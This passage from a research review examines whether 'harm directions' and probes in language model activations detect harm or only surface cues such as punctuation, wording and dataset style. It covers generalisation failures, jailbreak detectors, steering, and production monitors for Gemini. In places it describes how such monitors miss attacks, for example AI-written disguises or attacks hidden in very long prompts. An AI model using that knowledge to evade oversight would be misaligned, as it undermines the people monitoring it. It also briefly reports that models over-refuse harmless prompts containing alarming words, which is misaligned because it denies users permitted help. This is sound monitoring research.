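A share of 95 per cent requires an average cosine of about 0.95, far above the 0.26 for moral foundations. The model may have a single representation of harm for all 55 kinds, or the directions may be similar because every probe was trained against the same safe prompts. In the simplified calculation above, subtracting the same baseline from unrelated concepts gives a cosine of 0.5 and a share of 51 per cent. The share would be higher if the baseline were further from all the concepts than they were from one another. This is plausible here because the harmful questions come from one dataset and the Alpaca prompts from another, with a different style and purpose. Training probes for 55 harmless topics from one source against the same Alpaca prompts would help to distinguish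 between the explanations. If those directions were also nearly identical, the 95 per cent share would be little evidence of a single representation of harm.

Other results in the paper also point to the comparison set as a possible explanation. Shah and colleagues listed the words with the highest harm scores in a separate collection of text. Some fit their category, such as "terrorism" for weapons, but the probe for employment scams also gave high scores to "say", "top" and "stopped". The lists for weapons and data theft shared nine of their ten words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman", even though the two probes read different layers. These words seem to reflect news reporting more than either kind of harm.

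The probes also transferred poorly. They averaged 90 per cent accuracy on held-out data from the original sources. When Shah and colleagues combined the 55 probes and tested them on 100 new harmful prompts and 100 school maths problems, accuracy averaged 65 per cent across layers, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some middle layers did better, but the average is poor for a general harm detector, since maths problems are very different from harmful requests.

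The information that separates the two sets of prompts extends beyond the one dominant direction. When the researchers deleted each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what remained, accuracy fell only from about 90 to 87 per cent. The dominance of one direction is therefore a finding about which directions the training procedure selects, and it does not mean that the model stores harm in only one place.

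Subtracting the dominant direction from Llama's activations made the model safer, reducing the success rate of one automated jailbreak method from 94 to 50 per cent. In Qwen2 7B, the same method succeeded every time with or without steering. The direction evidently affects Llama's behaviour, but it could do so by representing harm, triggering refusal, or making a request look more like an ordinary Alpaca prompt.

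### What the contrast set does

Much of the disagreement between these studies may come from what each one subtracted. A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let a be what harm adds to an activation, w what moral wrongness adds, and n what any breach of expectations adds. Each of the four other foundations also adds a vector of its own, and b is the average of those four. Suppose that a, w, n and the four foundation vectors all have length one and are perpendicular. A cruel act then has the activation a + w + n, a breach of convention has n, and neutral text has none of these. The three contrasts give

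- harm minus neutral text: a + w + n
- harm minus other wrongs: a − b
- harm minus breaches of convention: a + w

Only a appears in all three. The first two vectors have a cosine of 0.52, although a researcher could reasonably call either one the harm direction. They also rank stories differently:

| Story | Minus neutral text | Minus other wrongs | Minus convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man poisons a neighbour | 3 | 1 | 2 |
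| A falling tree injures a hiker | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A man breaks a promise, and nobody is worse off | 2 | −0.25 | 1 |
| A guest wears pyjamas to a wedding | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The harmless broken promise scores higher than the injured hiker when the contrast is neutral text, because the vector then reflects wrongness and unexpectedness as well as harm. The two score the same when the contrast is breaches of convention. Both harmful stories score higher than both harmless ones only when the contrast is other wrongs.

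But that contrast counts other kinds of wrong as evidence against harm. A betrayal that also injures somebody would score 0.75, less than the falling tree. If other wrongs contain half as much harm as cruelty does, as a moderate version of the dyadic theory might predict, the vector becomes 0.5a − b, and harm makes up only half of its squared length.

Contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones gives another direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) paired requests such as one for help embezzling from an employer with one for help managing the employer's money honestly. It compared the direction extracted from these pairs with three others that separate morally loaded text from neutral text. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, about 85 per cent of the request direction lay outside the space that moral directions span, while in OLMo-3 the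 overlap was moderate. At least in GPT-OSS, a direction extracted from requests is therefore a poor substitute for one extracted from moral stories. A developer who wants to monitor users could reasonably start from the requests. For the hospital planner, it would make more sense to compare stories in which patients get hurt with similar stories in which they don't, and to include accidents so that the direction doesn't depend on somebody being to blame.

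## Tests on data that separate harm from its usual cues

A harm direction that reflects cues in its training data should misclassify texts where those cues are missing or misleading. Researchers check for this by testing under a distribution shift, meaning on data that differ from the data used to find the direction. The most informative shifts separate harm from a particular cue, for example with harmful requests in a friendly tone or harmless ones that contain the word "kill". Published results range from detectors that had looked nearly perfect but miss almost every harmful request in a new dataset to detectors that remain nearly perfect on kinds of jailbreak that were not in their training data.

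### Moving to new datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) report the most pessimistic results in *False Sense of Security*. They tested seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a support vector machine on the last layer's activation at the last token of each prompt. This method separates two groups by the widest possible gap, so it can pick up unnecessary cues. Accuracy was above 98 per cent when the training and test prompts came from the same two datasets, one harmful and one harmless.

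They then trained the classifier on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested it on three datasets it hadn't seen: Dolly, which contains harmless instructions, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the classifier labelled correctly for two of the models.

| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar data | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
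|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTails | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTails | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

For HarmBench and AdvBench, accuracy is the share of harmful requests flagged. In the last row, the classifier flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless instructions (5.4 per cent) than of AdvBench's harmful requests (0.4 per cent).

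Wang and colleagues suspected that the activation classifiers had learned phrasing and vocabulary. To check, they first trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use counts of words and short word sequences, not a model's activations. These were 84 to 100 per cent accurate on familiar data, and usually above 95. The datasets evidently contain enough surface clues to explain the original scores, but this doesn't prove that the activation classifiers relied on them. It would help to know whether both kinds of classifier failed on the same prompts in the new datasets. That would be much better evidence that they had learned the same clues.

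### Changing the meaning but keeping the phrasing

In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace only the dangerous words in harmful prompts with innocent ones, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A detector of harm should call the rewritten prompts harmless, but the classifiers flagged 63 to 92 per cent of them as malicious, depending on the model and dataset.

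GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewritten prompts, keeping their harmless meaning but changing the sentence structure. Accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 per cent. For Llama 3.1 8B on AdvBench, it rose from 20.6 to 96.0 per cent. Since the meaning was harmless in both versions, the wording must have caused the false alarms.

The experiment doesn't show that the classifiers relied only on wording. Testing that would have required GPT-4o to paraphrase the original harmful prompts as well. If the classifiers had called those paraphrases harmless too, they would have been responding to little besides phrasing; if not, to both phrasing and content. GPT-4o also had instructions to use replacement words that sound or look like the originals, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money", so some of the rewritten prompts may have been too odd to resemble anything in the harmless training set.

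The classifiers also reacted to individual words. Wang and colleagues tested them on the safe part of XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process". The classifiers wrongly flagged between 40 and 80 per cent of these prompts. Models themselves can be oversensitive to such words. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, found that adding one unrelated harm word to the end of a prompt raised refusal rates by 10 to 49 percentage points across eight models. A classifier that responds to "kill" may therefore be detecting something the model computes, but that doesn't make it a good measure of harm.

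### Threshold, sentence form and layer

Three features of the design could make the classifiers in *False Sense of Security* look worse than the directions behind them.

One is the fixed threshold. Suppose every Dolly prompt scored −3, every AdvBench prompt scored −1, and the classifier flagged anything above 0. It would miss every harmful request, even though its scores separated the two sets perfectly and the AUROC was 1. Wang and colleagues report accuracy but not AUROC. In the first row of the table, the classifier flagged 41.7 per cent of AdvBench and 14.0 per cent of Dolly, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.92. In the last row, it could be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.95. A monitor has to use some threshold, so these failures matter to anyone who would deploy the classifier as it stood, but they don't show how well the direction ranks new prompts.

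The training sets may also differ in sentence form. ForbiddenQuestions and BeaverTails contain mostly questions, while Alpaca has many commands and AdvBench consists of commands. A classifier that learned to associate questions with harm would do well in training but badly on AdvBench. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Dolly also contains many questions and the classifiers flagged only 5 to 21 per cent of it. It could still explain why the failures were worse after training on ForbiddenQuestions than on BeaverTails. If so, the classifier learned a cue, as the mixing derivation predicts, but mainly because nothing in its training data discouraged this.

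The choice of layer seems to matter less. The last layer prepares the model's next word, so a middle layer might represent the meaning of the prompt better. Wang and colleagues repeated the test from BeaverTails to AdvBench with the first, middle and last layers of three models. The middle layers caught 32 to 46 per cent of the harmful requests, compared with 34 to 43 per cent for the last layers. Using a different classifier or a model without instruction tuning didn't solve the problem either. But all these variations kept the same kind of training data and threshold.

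The models did much better when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful. Three of them correctly labelled 96.5 to 99.8 per cent of the harmful requests and nearly all the harmless ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the classifiers fail to use that understanding. This is plausible, but they asked only about the original datasets, where alarming words are a good guide to whether a request is harmful. Asking the models about the bread recipes and the Python process would have been a fairer comparison.

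### Reversing the link between style and harm

Karlekar and colleagues changed how often a known cue accompanies harm, rather than moving to a new dataset. They used plain and adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak; the adversarial ones contain the role-play and disguises typical of jailbreaks. In the 500-prompt training set, 95 per cent of the harmful prompts were adversarial and 95 per cent of the harmless ones were plain, so only about 25 prompts broke the pattern. The researchers then tested on prompts where the link between style and harm was the same, absent or reversed.

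Their method, CARE, gives each style its own correction to a shared direction. The score for an activation h from a prompt in style z is

score = w₀ · h + r_z · h + b

Here w₀ is the direction that both styles share, r_z is the correction for style z, and b is a constant. Both vectors have length one, and r_z must be perpendicular to w₀. The score becomes a probability as in an ordinary logistic probe. Training adjusts the vectors together so that the combined score predicts harm in each style. It can also require each correction to predict harm by itself, or penalise the shared direction for working better in one style than in the other. A researcher who doesn't know a new prompt's style can leave out r_z.

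The results for layer 10 of Gemma-2B are below. The first row shows the score that a rule based only on style would get. Steering measures how well the direction changes the model's behaviour on the reversed set, and lower is better.

| Method | Same link | No link | Reversed link | Steering (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style alone | 95 | 50 | 5 | – |
| Difference in means | 94.7 | 69.3 | 44.0 | 0.044 |
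| Logistic probe | 94.5 | 70.8 | 46.5 | 0.81 |
| CARE, shared direction | 91.0 | 86.8 | 81.5 | 0.010 |
| CARE with style correction | 96.7 | 70.4 | 43.4 | 0.006 |

The difference in means falls to 44.0 per cent but stays well above 5, so it captures some information about harm as well as style. A detector has to do more than recognise jailbreak style to classify the prompts that broke the training pattern, which are plain harmful requests and adversarial harmless ones. Comparing the same-link and reversed scores shows that the difference in means gets about 41 per cent of these prompts right, while CARE's shared direction gets about 81 per cent right.

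CARE doesn't solve the problem in general. At layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B, the shared direction's accuracy fell from 93.6 to 51.5 per cent when the link was reversed, while the difference in means fell from 94.0 to 22.7. By the same calculation, CARE's accuracy on prompts that broke the pattern was about 49 per cent, no better than guessing. The shared direction partly carried over to another dataset. On 400 WildGuard prompts balanced for harm and style, it reached 79.7 per cent in Gemma-2B and 67.9 at layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 66.5 and 64.4 for the best competing methods.

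It is also unclear whether CARE works for the reason it was designed to. It needs a style label for each training prompt. On a separate task about singular and plural subjects, Karlekar and colleagues randomly flipped up to half of the context labels. With half of them flipped, a two-valued label contains no information, yet the shared direction's accuracy under the reversed link fell only from 77.6 to 75.0 per cent in one model and stayed above 83 per cent in another. They count this as robustness to labelling errors, but it also suggests that much of the improvement came from something other than the labels, perhaps from fixing the length of each direction. Nobody appears to have repeated the check for harm.

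Accuracy falls less when the test data changes the mix of topics without making topic a misleading clue. For offensive text, Karlekar and colleagues trained on a ToxiGen sample in which 65 per cent of the statements were about LGBTQ people, then tested on statements spread evenly across eight groups. In a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model, accuracy fell from 78.3 to 71.7 per cent for the difference in means and from 87.2 to 83.1 per cent for CARE's shared direction.

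### Good steering with poor measurement

The steering results don't follow the same pattern as the accuracy results. Karlekar and colleagues pushed the model towards refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones, the opposite of its usual behaviour. They then compared the probabilities of two openings, an apology for being unable to help and "Certainly! Here". The steering figure is the probability per token of the opening that suits the prompt, divided by that of the other opening. A figure below 1 means the push made the wrong opening the more likely one.

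On the reversed set in Gemma-2B, the difference in means classified fewer than half of the prompts correctly, but steering with it made the wrong opening about 23 times as likely per token (a steering figure of 0.044). The logistic probe had about the same accuracy but hardly steered the model. At layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B, the difference in means failed at both classification and steering, with an accuracy of 22.7 per cent and a steering figure of 2.20.

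The mixing derivation, in which the difference in means is the harm vector plus a multiple of the cue vector, may explain the Gemma result. When the direction is used to score a new text, the cue can dominate the score. Adding the direction to an activation adds the whole harm vector along with the cue, and the cue interferes little if it has little effect on refusal in later layers. The direction can therefore steer refusal well even if it measures harm poorly. A researcher who saw only the steering result could easily and wrongly conclude that the direction measured harm.

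A direction that earlier researchers had chosen for its effect on refusal gave an even more extreme result. In Gemma-2B it steered strongly on all three test sets, with figures between 0.009 and 0.029, but its accuracy was 50.0, 49.3 and 50.0 per cent. Scores so consistently close to 50 per cent suggest that it gave nearly every prompt the same label. The threshold may therefore have been wrong. If so, the direction could still rank prompts reasonably well, which AUROC would have measured.

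### Nearly perfect detection of new jailbreaks

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported much better results in 2025. They trained linear probes on layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model to detect harmful intent. A jailbroken request counted as harmful even if the model complied, so the labels didn't simply record refusals.

Their training data were more varied than those in *False Sense of Security*. They started with HarmBench and Alpaca, then added four kinds of jailbreak to the harmful prompts, including role-play and a nonsense suffix found by computer search. They also turned harmful prompts into harmless ones, for example by asking how many words a harmful text contained or telling the model to ignore it. A probe that flagged every prompt that mentioned a bomb would wrongly flag any of these harmless prompts that mentioned one.

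The shifted test set used two other jailbreaks and two other harmless transformations, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful text in capitals. It also included AdvBench, ordinary chat prompts and harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. The probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on the shifted set. Harmful intent was therefore linearly decodable, at least for this range of prompts.

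The researchers had first removed some cues from the data. In an early version, they noticed that one of the best features for separating the two sets responded to question marks, because Alpaca contained questions while the harmful prompts were all commands. They also found other differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and made the formatting uniform. They acknowledge that without these changes the linear probes would presumably have learned the same cues and generalised less well.

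Jailbreak style may have remained as a cue, since Smith and colleagues describe adding jailbreaks to the harmful prompts but not to the harmless ones. If role-play with an evil character appeared only in harmful prompts, a probe could use that style to classify a new jailbreak of the same sort as harmful. WildJailbreak's harmless adversarial prompts can test for this, because a probe that relies on jailbreak style will flag them. The shifted set also contains plain prompts, so jailbreak style is unlikely to explain the whole result.

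### Whether sparse features generalise better

Smith and colleagues found that probes using about 20 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did well on familiar data but worse than an ordinary probe on the shifted set. Extra SAE training on chat data closed about half the gap. The best single feature couldn't fit even the training set. They had expected SAE probes to do better under a shift, because if an SAE had one feature for danger and another for punctuation, a probe limited to a few features could use the first and leave out the second.

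Part of the reason was that the SAE lost information that mattered for unfamiliar prompts. When the researchers trained a full linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations, its AUROC was 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe's on familiar data but 0.048 lower on the shifted set.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion with a broader comparison. It compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods on 113 classification tasks, most of them unrelated to harm, when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. SAE probes sometimes did better on individual tasks but had no consistent advantage. On eight tasks with shifted test data, logistic regression on the raw activations usually generalised better than SAE probes.

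One of their examples shows how a direction can fail even when it hasn't learned an irrelevant cue. A single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English prompts with an AUROC of 0.99, but when the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64. The feature tracked the right concept, but mostly in English. A harm feature might similarly track real harm but cover only violence, or only harm described in blunt language.

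SAEs were more useful for finding faults in the data. On a task that separated human text from AI text, one SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.82 and responded mostly to full stops. The AI texts usually ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Kantamneni and colleagues could also find this fault without an SAE, by running the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text. The highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation. This method takes little compute and would work for any harm direction, although it may miss a cue that contributes only a little to the score.

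In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh report that several apparent advantages of SAEs disappeared when they used stronger ordinary methods for comparison. A commenter objects that the study used the same layer for all 113 tasks. At a layer where the model has no clean feature for a concept, an ordinary probe can still do well by combining many features that are weakly related to it, while a sparse probe can't. One of the researchers doubted that testing more layers would change much. The objection also gives a reason to doubt the ordinary probe, because a probe that succeeds by combining many weakly related features may not be detecting the concept at all.

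The evidence on SAE probes is mixed. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested probes of GPT-4o on passages that experts had labelled for violence or harassment. On data similar to the training data, SAE probes that took each feature's highest value anywhere in the passage did better than ordinary probes on the last token. On other languages or longer conversations, the SAE probes sometimes did worse than ordinary probes that were equally accurate on data similar to the training data.

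Tillman and Mossing got the most reliable generalisation by asking the model a question about the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and then probing the activations at the end of the question. This fits the finding that models can answer questions about harm better than some probes can detect it. But the question may cause the model to make a judgment it otherwise wouldn't, so the probe's success is weak evidence that the model represents harm while doing something else.

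### Probes for a deployed model

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests probes for one kind of harm, requests for help with cyberattacks, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to detect because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. Experts therefore supplied harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as asking how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach.

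The researchers trained the probes on short prompts and some conversations, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, where an attack might come before, between or after large amounts of ordinary code. They chose thresholds on separate data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The table gives percentage error rates for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when it was asked to classify the prompts directly.

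| Error | Linear, average | Linear, highest moving average | Rolling attention | Asking Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed short attacks | 13.7 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Missed long-prompt attacks | 99.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Missed known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Missed AI-written disguises | 47.6 | 14.2 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| False alarms, attack-like short requests | 11.4 | 16.8 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
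| False alarms, attack-like conversations | 8.2 | 75.4 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| False alarms, long ordinary prompts | 0.5 | 13.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The first two probes have the same training but combine the scores of individual tokens differently. The first averages them over the whole prompt. Suppose 50 attack tokens each score 4 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 1.5, which is above a threshold of 0. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens it is almost exactly −1, so the probe misses the attack even though it scored every token correctly. The second probe keeps a moving average and uses its highest value, which a long stretch of ordinary code can't lower.

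Taking a maximum also has a drawback, because a longer prompt offers more chances for a false alarm. If one ordinary token in a million scores too high by accident, a prompt of 900,000 tokens has about a 59 per cent chance of containing at least one. The rolling attention probe reduces both problems. It learns which tokens to weight more heavily, averages over windows of ten tokens, and takes the highest average.

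So the failure on long prompts came mostly from how the probe combined its scores, and the direction itself may have been adequate. These results probably also understate how well a plain linear probe can perform. On other datasets, Kramár and colleagues found that their version had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for standard logistic regression, because they had tuned the training for larger probes.

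Other failures don't have such a simple cause. The rolling attention probe missed 42.5 per cent of attacks that another AI had worked into a story. Gemini missed only about a fifth of these, but it gave more false alarms than the probe on requests that resembled attacks. No method was best on every kind of prompt. For a deployed monitor, Kramár and colleagues recommend letting the probe handle clear cases and passing uncertain ones to a language model.

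### What could reconcile the results

The training data probably explain most of the difference between the good and bad results. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources, and the classifier was given no examples showing that a dangerous word or a familiar phrasing could be innocent. Smith and colleagues removed several such clues and added harmless prompts built from harmful text. Results in *False Sense of Security* also suggest that data matter. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, replacing ForbiddenQuestions with BeaverTails in training raised the share of AdvBench prompts caught from 2.3 to 43.4 per cent. Across different layers, the share varied only between 32.5 and 46.0 per cent.

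The metric explains some of the rest, since one direction could have an AUROC of 0.999 and still catch only 0.4 per cent of harmful prompts at a badly placed threshold. Even if a model represents a concept well, a new dataset might raise or lower every score, and the researcher would then only need to set a new threshold. But a badly placed threshold can't explain why the classifiers still flagged the rewritten prompts. Those prompts scored like harmful ones, which is a fault in the ranking.

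Where researchers read the activations may also affect the results. Smith and colleagues used a middle layer, and either took the highest score over all the tokens or used the token that marks the end of the user's turn. They suggest that the model gathers information about harm at that token. The choice of token also matters for Latent Guard, a detector covered with the steering experiments. In *False Sense of Security*, changing the layer didn't fix the classifiers, but nobody combined a better layer and token with better training data.

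The shifts also differ in severity. New jailbreaks can leave most of the old cues in place, whereas Karlekar and colleagues deliberately reversed what one cue indicated. The resulting drop to 44 per cent shows how much the direction relied on that cue, which a test on similar data wouldn't show, but it doesn't predict the same drop in ordinary use.

Even an excellent result on new data doesn't establish what the direction represents. Suppose a probe has no access to harm itself but combines thirty independent cues, each with an AUROC of only 0.71. If each cue's scores follow a bell curve, the thirty together have an AUROC of 0.999. The probe will generalise almost perfectly as long as most of the cues are as informative in the new data as they were in the original data. Smith and colleagues allow for something like this when they say the probe might capture a mixture of many concepts. Such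 a probe may be good enough for monitoring, though not for defining a planner's goal.

The simplest way to settle the disagreement would be to swap the tests. Researchers could train a probe on the varied data that Smith and colleagues used and run it on the bread recipes and their paraphrases. They could also calculate AUROC at a middle layer for a probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca. If the first probe classified the recipes as harmless and still flagged the text about bombs, the earlier failure would be due mainly to the training data.

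### Controls for a credible test

A claim that a direction measures harm, and not just the cues in its data, needs most of the following:

- Harmful and harmless prompts both with and without each suspected cue, and separate results for all four combinations. An overall accuracy of 95 per cent can hide complete failure on the exceptions.
- Edits that change harm but not wording, and edits that change wording but not harm. People should check that the edited prompts make sense and still deserve their labels.
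- Word-count classifiers that train and test on the same shifted data as the probe. It is not enough to compare them on familiar data, where both may be close to perfect.
- AUROC, together with misses and false alarms at a threshold chosen on other data. The harmful and harmless test prompts should come from the same source where possible, or the AUROC may only measure the difference between two sources.
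- A fixed rule for choosing the layer, token and way of combining scores, which doesn't use the final test set. Researchers should report how much the result changes with other reasonable choices.
- A search for cues that nobody suspected, for example by running the direction over general text and reading the passages that score highest.
- The same procedure on an untrained model with random weights, to see how high a score the words alone can produce. The next section covers this comparison.

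Most of the detectors above also cover only requests or offensive text. To support a claim about harm more generally, researchers would have to apply the same controls to stories that contain no requests.

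## Harm directions across training runs, checkpoints and languages

A language model with random weights has no concept of harm. If a harm direction works as well in such a model as in a trained one, it must depend on the words and form of the texts. Researchers can therefore test for such cues without guessing them in advance. A direction that represents harm should fail before training and improve during it. It should also reappear in a second model trained the same way and work in every language the model handles well. Agreement between models or languages is weaker evidence than the comparison with an untrained model, because models that rely on the same cue will also agree.

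### Before training begins

An untrained model still passes on information about its input. Each token starts with its own random vector, and the layers mix these vectors at random. The activation at the last token is therefore roughly

h ≈ e_last + M × (average of the earlier tokens' vectors)

where e_last is the last token's own vector and M is a random matrix. A difference in means can therefore separate harmful from harmless texts by vocabulary alone.

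Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi, in *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, tracked harm directions across 39 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo 3 7B, from the random starting weights to the finished chat model. For each of seven BeaverTails categories, they took the difference between the model's mean activations on 1,000 harmful prompts and on 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions. They used activations from layer 15 at every checkpoint, because a general harm direction had worked best there in the finished model.

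The AUROC on new prompts from the same sources was about 0.9 when the weights were still close to their random starting values, and the seven categories followed almost identical curves after that. A direction for truth, extracted from true and false statements about cities, started lower and rose during pretraining. So the method doesn't give every concept a high score in an untrained model, and the harm datasets probably contain unusually strong clues.

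To remove some of those clues, the researchers had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary while keeping their meaning. At early checkpoints, AUROC for some categories fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, but for violence and privacy it stayed near 1, even with random weights. Punctuation may be one reason. The instructions for rewriting the harmful prompts asked for the same mix of punctuation, and most BeaverTails prompts are questions, so a question mark could still reveal which prompts were harmful.

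A better test used the rewritten datasets from Wang and colleagues, in which harmless prompts copy the structure of harmful ones (the bread recipe in place of the bomb). AUROC was near 0.5 with random weights and mostly rose with training, as expected if the model has to learn what the direction measures. With paraphrased harmless prompts, high scores reappeared early in training. Paraphrasing had changed the sentence structure of only the harmless prompts, so structure again distinguished the two sets.

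The rise on the structure-matched prompts is the study's best evidence that the direction reflects something the model learned in training. But learning word meanings could cause this rise even if the direction doesn't represent harm. Before training, "bomb" and "grenade" have unrelated vectors, so a direction extracted from prompts about grenades won't detect a prompt about bombs. After training, their vectors are similar, so the score would rise even if the direction tracked only the topic of weapons. Testing each checkpoint on harmless questions about weapons would help to show whether the direction tracks harm or only the topic.

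Pace and colleagues also extracted directions from randomly shuffled labels, 20 times at each checkpoint. The average AUROC was 0.51, as expected, but at later checkpoints individual runs scored far above or below that. Suppose that by chance 51 per cent of one shuffled group and 49 per cent of the other are harmful. The difference in means is then

v = 0.02 × (harmful average − harmless average) + noise

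If the two kinds of text lie far enough apart, the small imbalance left after shuffling the labels is enough to point v towards harm or away from it. Because AUROC ignores the length of v, a single run with shuffled labels is an unreliable control.

### How the direction changes during training

Directions extracted after about 80,000 steps of pretraining also worked at later checkpoints, including those after fine-tuning. Directions from 1,000 and 10,000 steps worked during pretraining but got worse afterwards. This suggests that a stable direction forms partway through pretraining. However, the direction from the random starting weights, which can't represent harm, also reached a high AUROC at late checkpoints. A direction's success at other checkpoints therefore doesn't prove that it represents harm, at least when tested on prompts from the original sources.

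The cosines between harm directions from different checkpoints fell into three blocks: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and everything after fine-tuning. The largest single shift came with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on example conversations. The direction then changed little during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* reports that safety-related values in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 chat model rise during supervised fine-tuning and fall during DPO, mostly because the model refuses less often. The refusal rate can therefore change while the harm direction stays nearly the same.

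Harm directions can shift at fine-tuning without a change in the model's concept of harm. All seven categories shifted together, and during training the average activation on harmless prompts moved at the same times as the averages on harmful ones. Pace and colleagues think training reorganised the whole space. If training had only rotated the space, the cosine between old and new harm directions would fall even though the model still represented exactly the same things.

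*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports that instruction tuning shifts the harm direction by different amounts in different model families. The direction turned by 17 to 39 degrees in small Qwen and Llama models (cosines of 0.96 to 0.78) and by 73 degrees in Gemma-3 (a cosine of 0.29). At a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless prompts, the tuned Gemma model's own direction caught 75 per cent of harmful prompts, while the direction from before tuning caught 17.5 per cent.

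But Llorente-Saguer found an angle of about the same size without changing the model. Two directions at the same layer were about 73 degrees apart, one based on the highest value each activation dimension reached across the prompt and the other read at the last token after the instruction. Both separated harmful from harmless prompts well. A large angle between two harm directions can therefore come from how they were read, so comparisons across training have to use the same method throughout, as Pace and colleagues did.

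### Related categories and an uneven steering effect

The seven category directions in OLMo stayed related throughout training but didn't merge into one. Drugs and weapons, financial crime, non-violent wrongdoing and violence formed a fairly tight group. Discrimination and hate speech were further from this group, and privacy was the clearest outlier. Privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to general harm at fine-tuning. By contrast, Shah and colleagues found that the directions for 55 kinds of harmful question were almost identical in Llama 3.1 8B. Both studies used Alpaca for the harmless examples, so that choice alone can't explain the difference.

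The shared Alpaca baseline does make the similarities in OLMo hard to interpret. Pace and colleagues compared each category with a general harm direction built from all seven. Suppose the seven category averages and the Alpaca average were perpendicular vectors of length one, so that the categories had nothing in common. The cosine between one category's direction and the general direction would still be

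(1 + 1/7) / (√(1 + 1/7) × √2) = √(4/7) ≈ 0.76

A value of 0.76 would therefore not be evidence of a common idea of harm. Much of the grouping also appeared in a model with random weights, which suggests that it began as a similarity in vocabulary or phrasing. Privacy might differ from the other categories because the model represents it as a different kind of harm, or because questions about addresses and phone numbers share few words with questions about weapons. Repeating the comparison with matched harmless prompts for each category would help distinguish these explanations.

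The researchers then used directions from six checkpoints to steer the finished chat model. Directions from the earliest checkpoints either produced incoherent text or had no reliable effect on refusal. Directions from about 100,000 steps onwards changed refusal in the expected way, and those from after fine-tuning had much stronger effects. Accurate detection came long before useful steering, which is another reason to distrust the AUROC at early checkpoints.

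Adding the harm direction sometimes made the model refuse nearly every prompt, while subtracting it reduced refusals only modestly. This is partly because the model already refused about 31 per cent of the mixed test prompts, so refusal could rise by 69 percentage points but fall by only 31. But most of those refusals remained after subtraction. Pace and colleagues suggest that harm is only one of the things that lead the model to refuse. The direction may also capture only part of the model's representation of harm, so that subtracting it leaves the rest in place.

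### Agreement between separately trained models

Two models that start from different random weights have unrelated coordinates, so a low cosine between their harm directions wouldn't be evidence that they represent harm differently. Researchers can instead give both models the same prompts and compare the prompts' scores along each model's harm direction.

Harm scores can agree almost perfectly across models if they all depend on the instruction's final punctuation mark. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) read a harm direction at the instruction's last token in models from 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of them, the identity of that token explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variance in harm scores. In the data used to extract the direction, 84 per cent of harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19 per cent of harmless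 ones.

Llorente-Saguer noticed that final punctuation alone nearly separated AdvBench from Alpaca, and stripped it from every prompt before extracting directions. Across 12 models, the difference in means still had an average AUROC of 0.975 on a test set that included three datasets not used for extraction. Harm directions therefore must pick up more than punctuation, though they can pick up little else if researchers leave it in.

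Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, measured agreement among 15 chat models from four developers. For each pair of models, they took the prompts that one refused and the other answered. They then calculated how well each model's harm score predicted its own refusals, and combined the two AUROCs:

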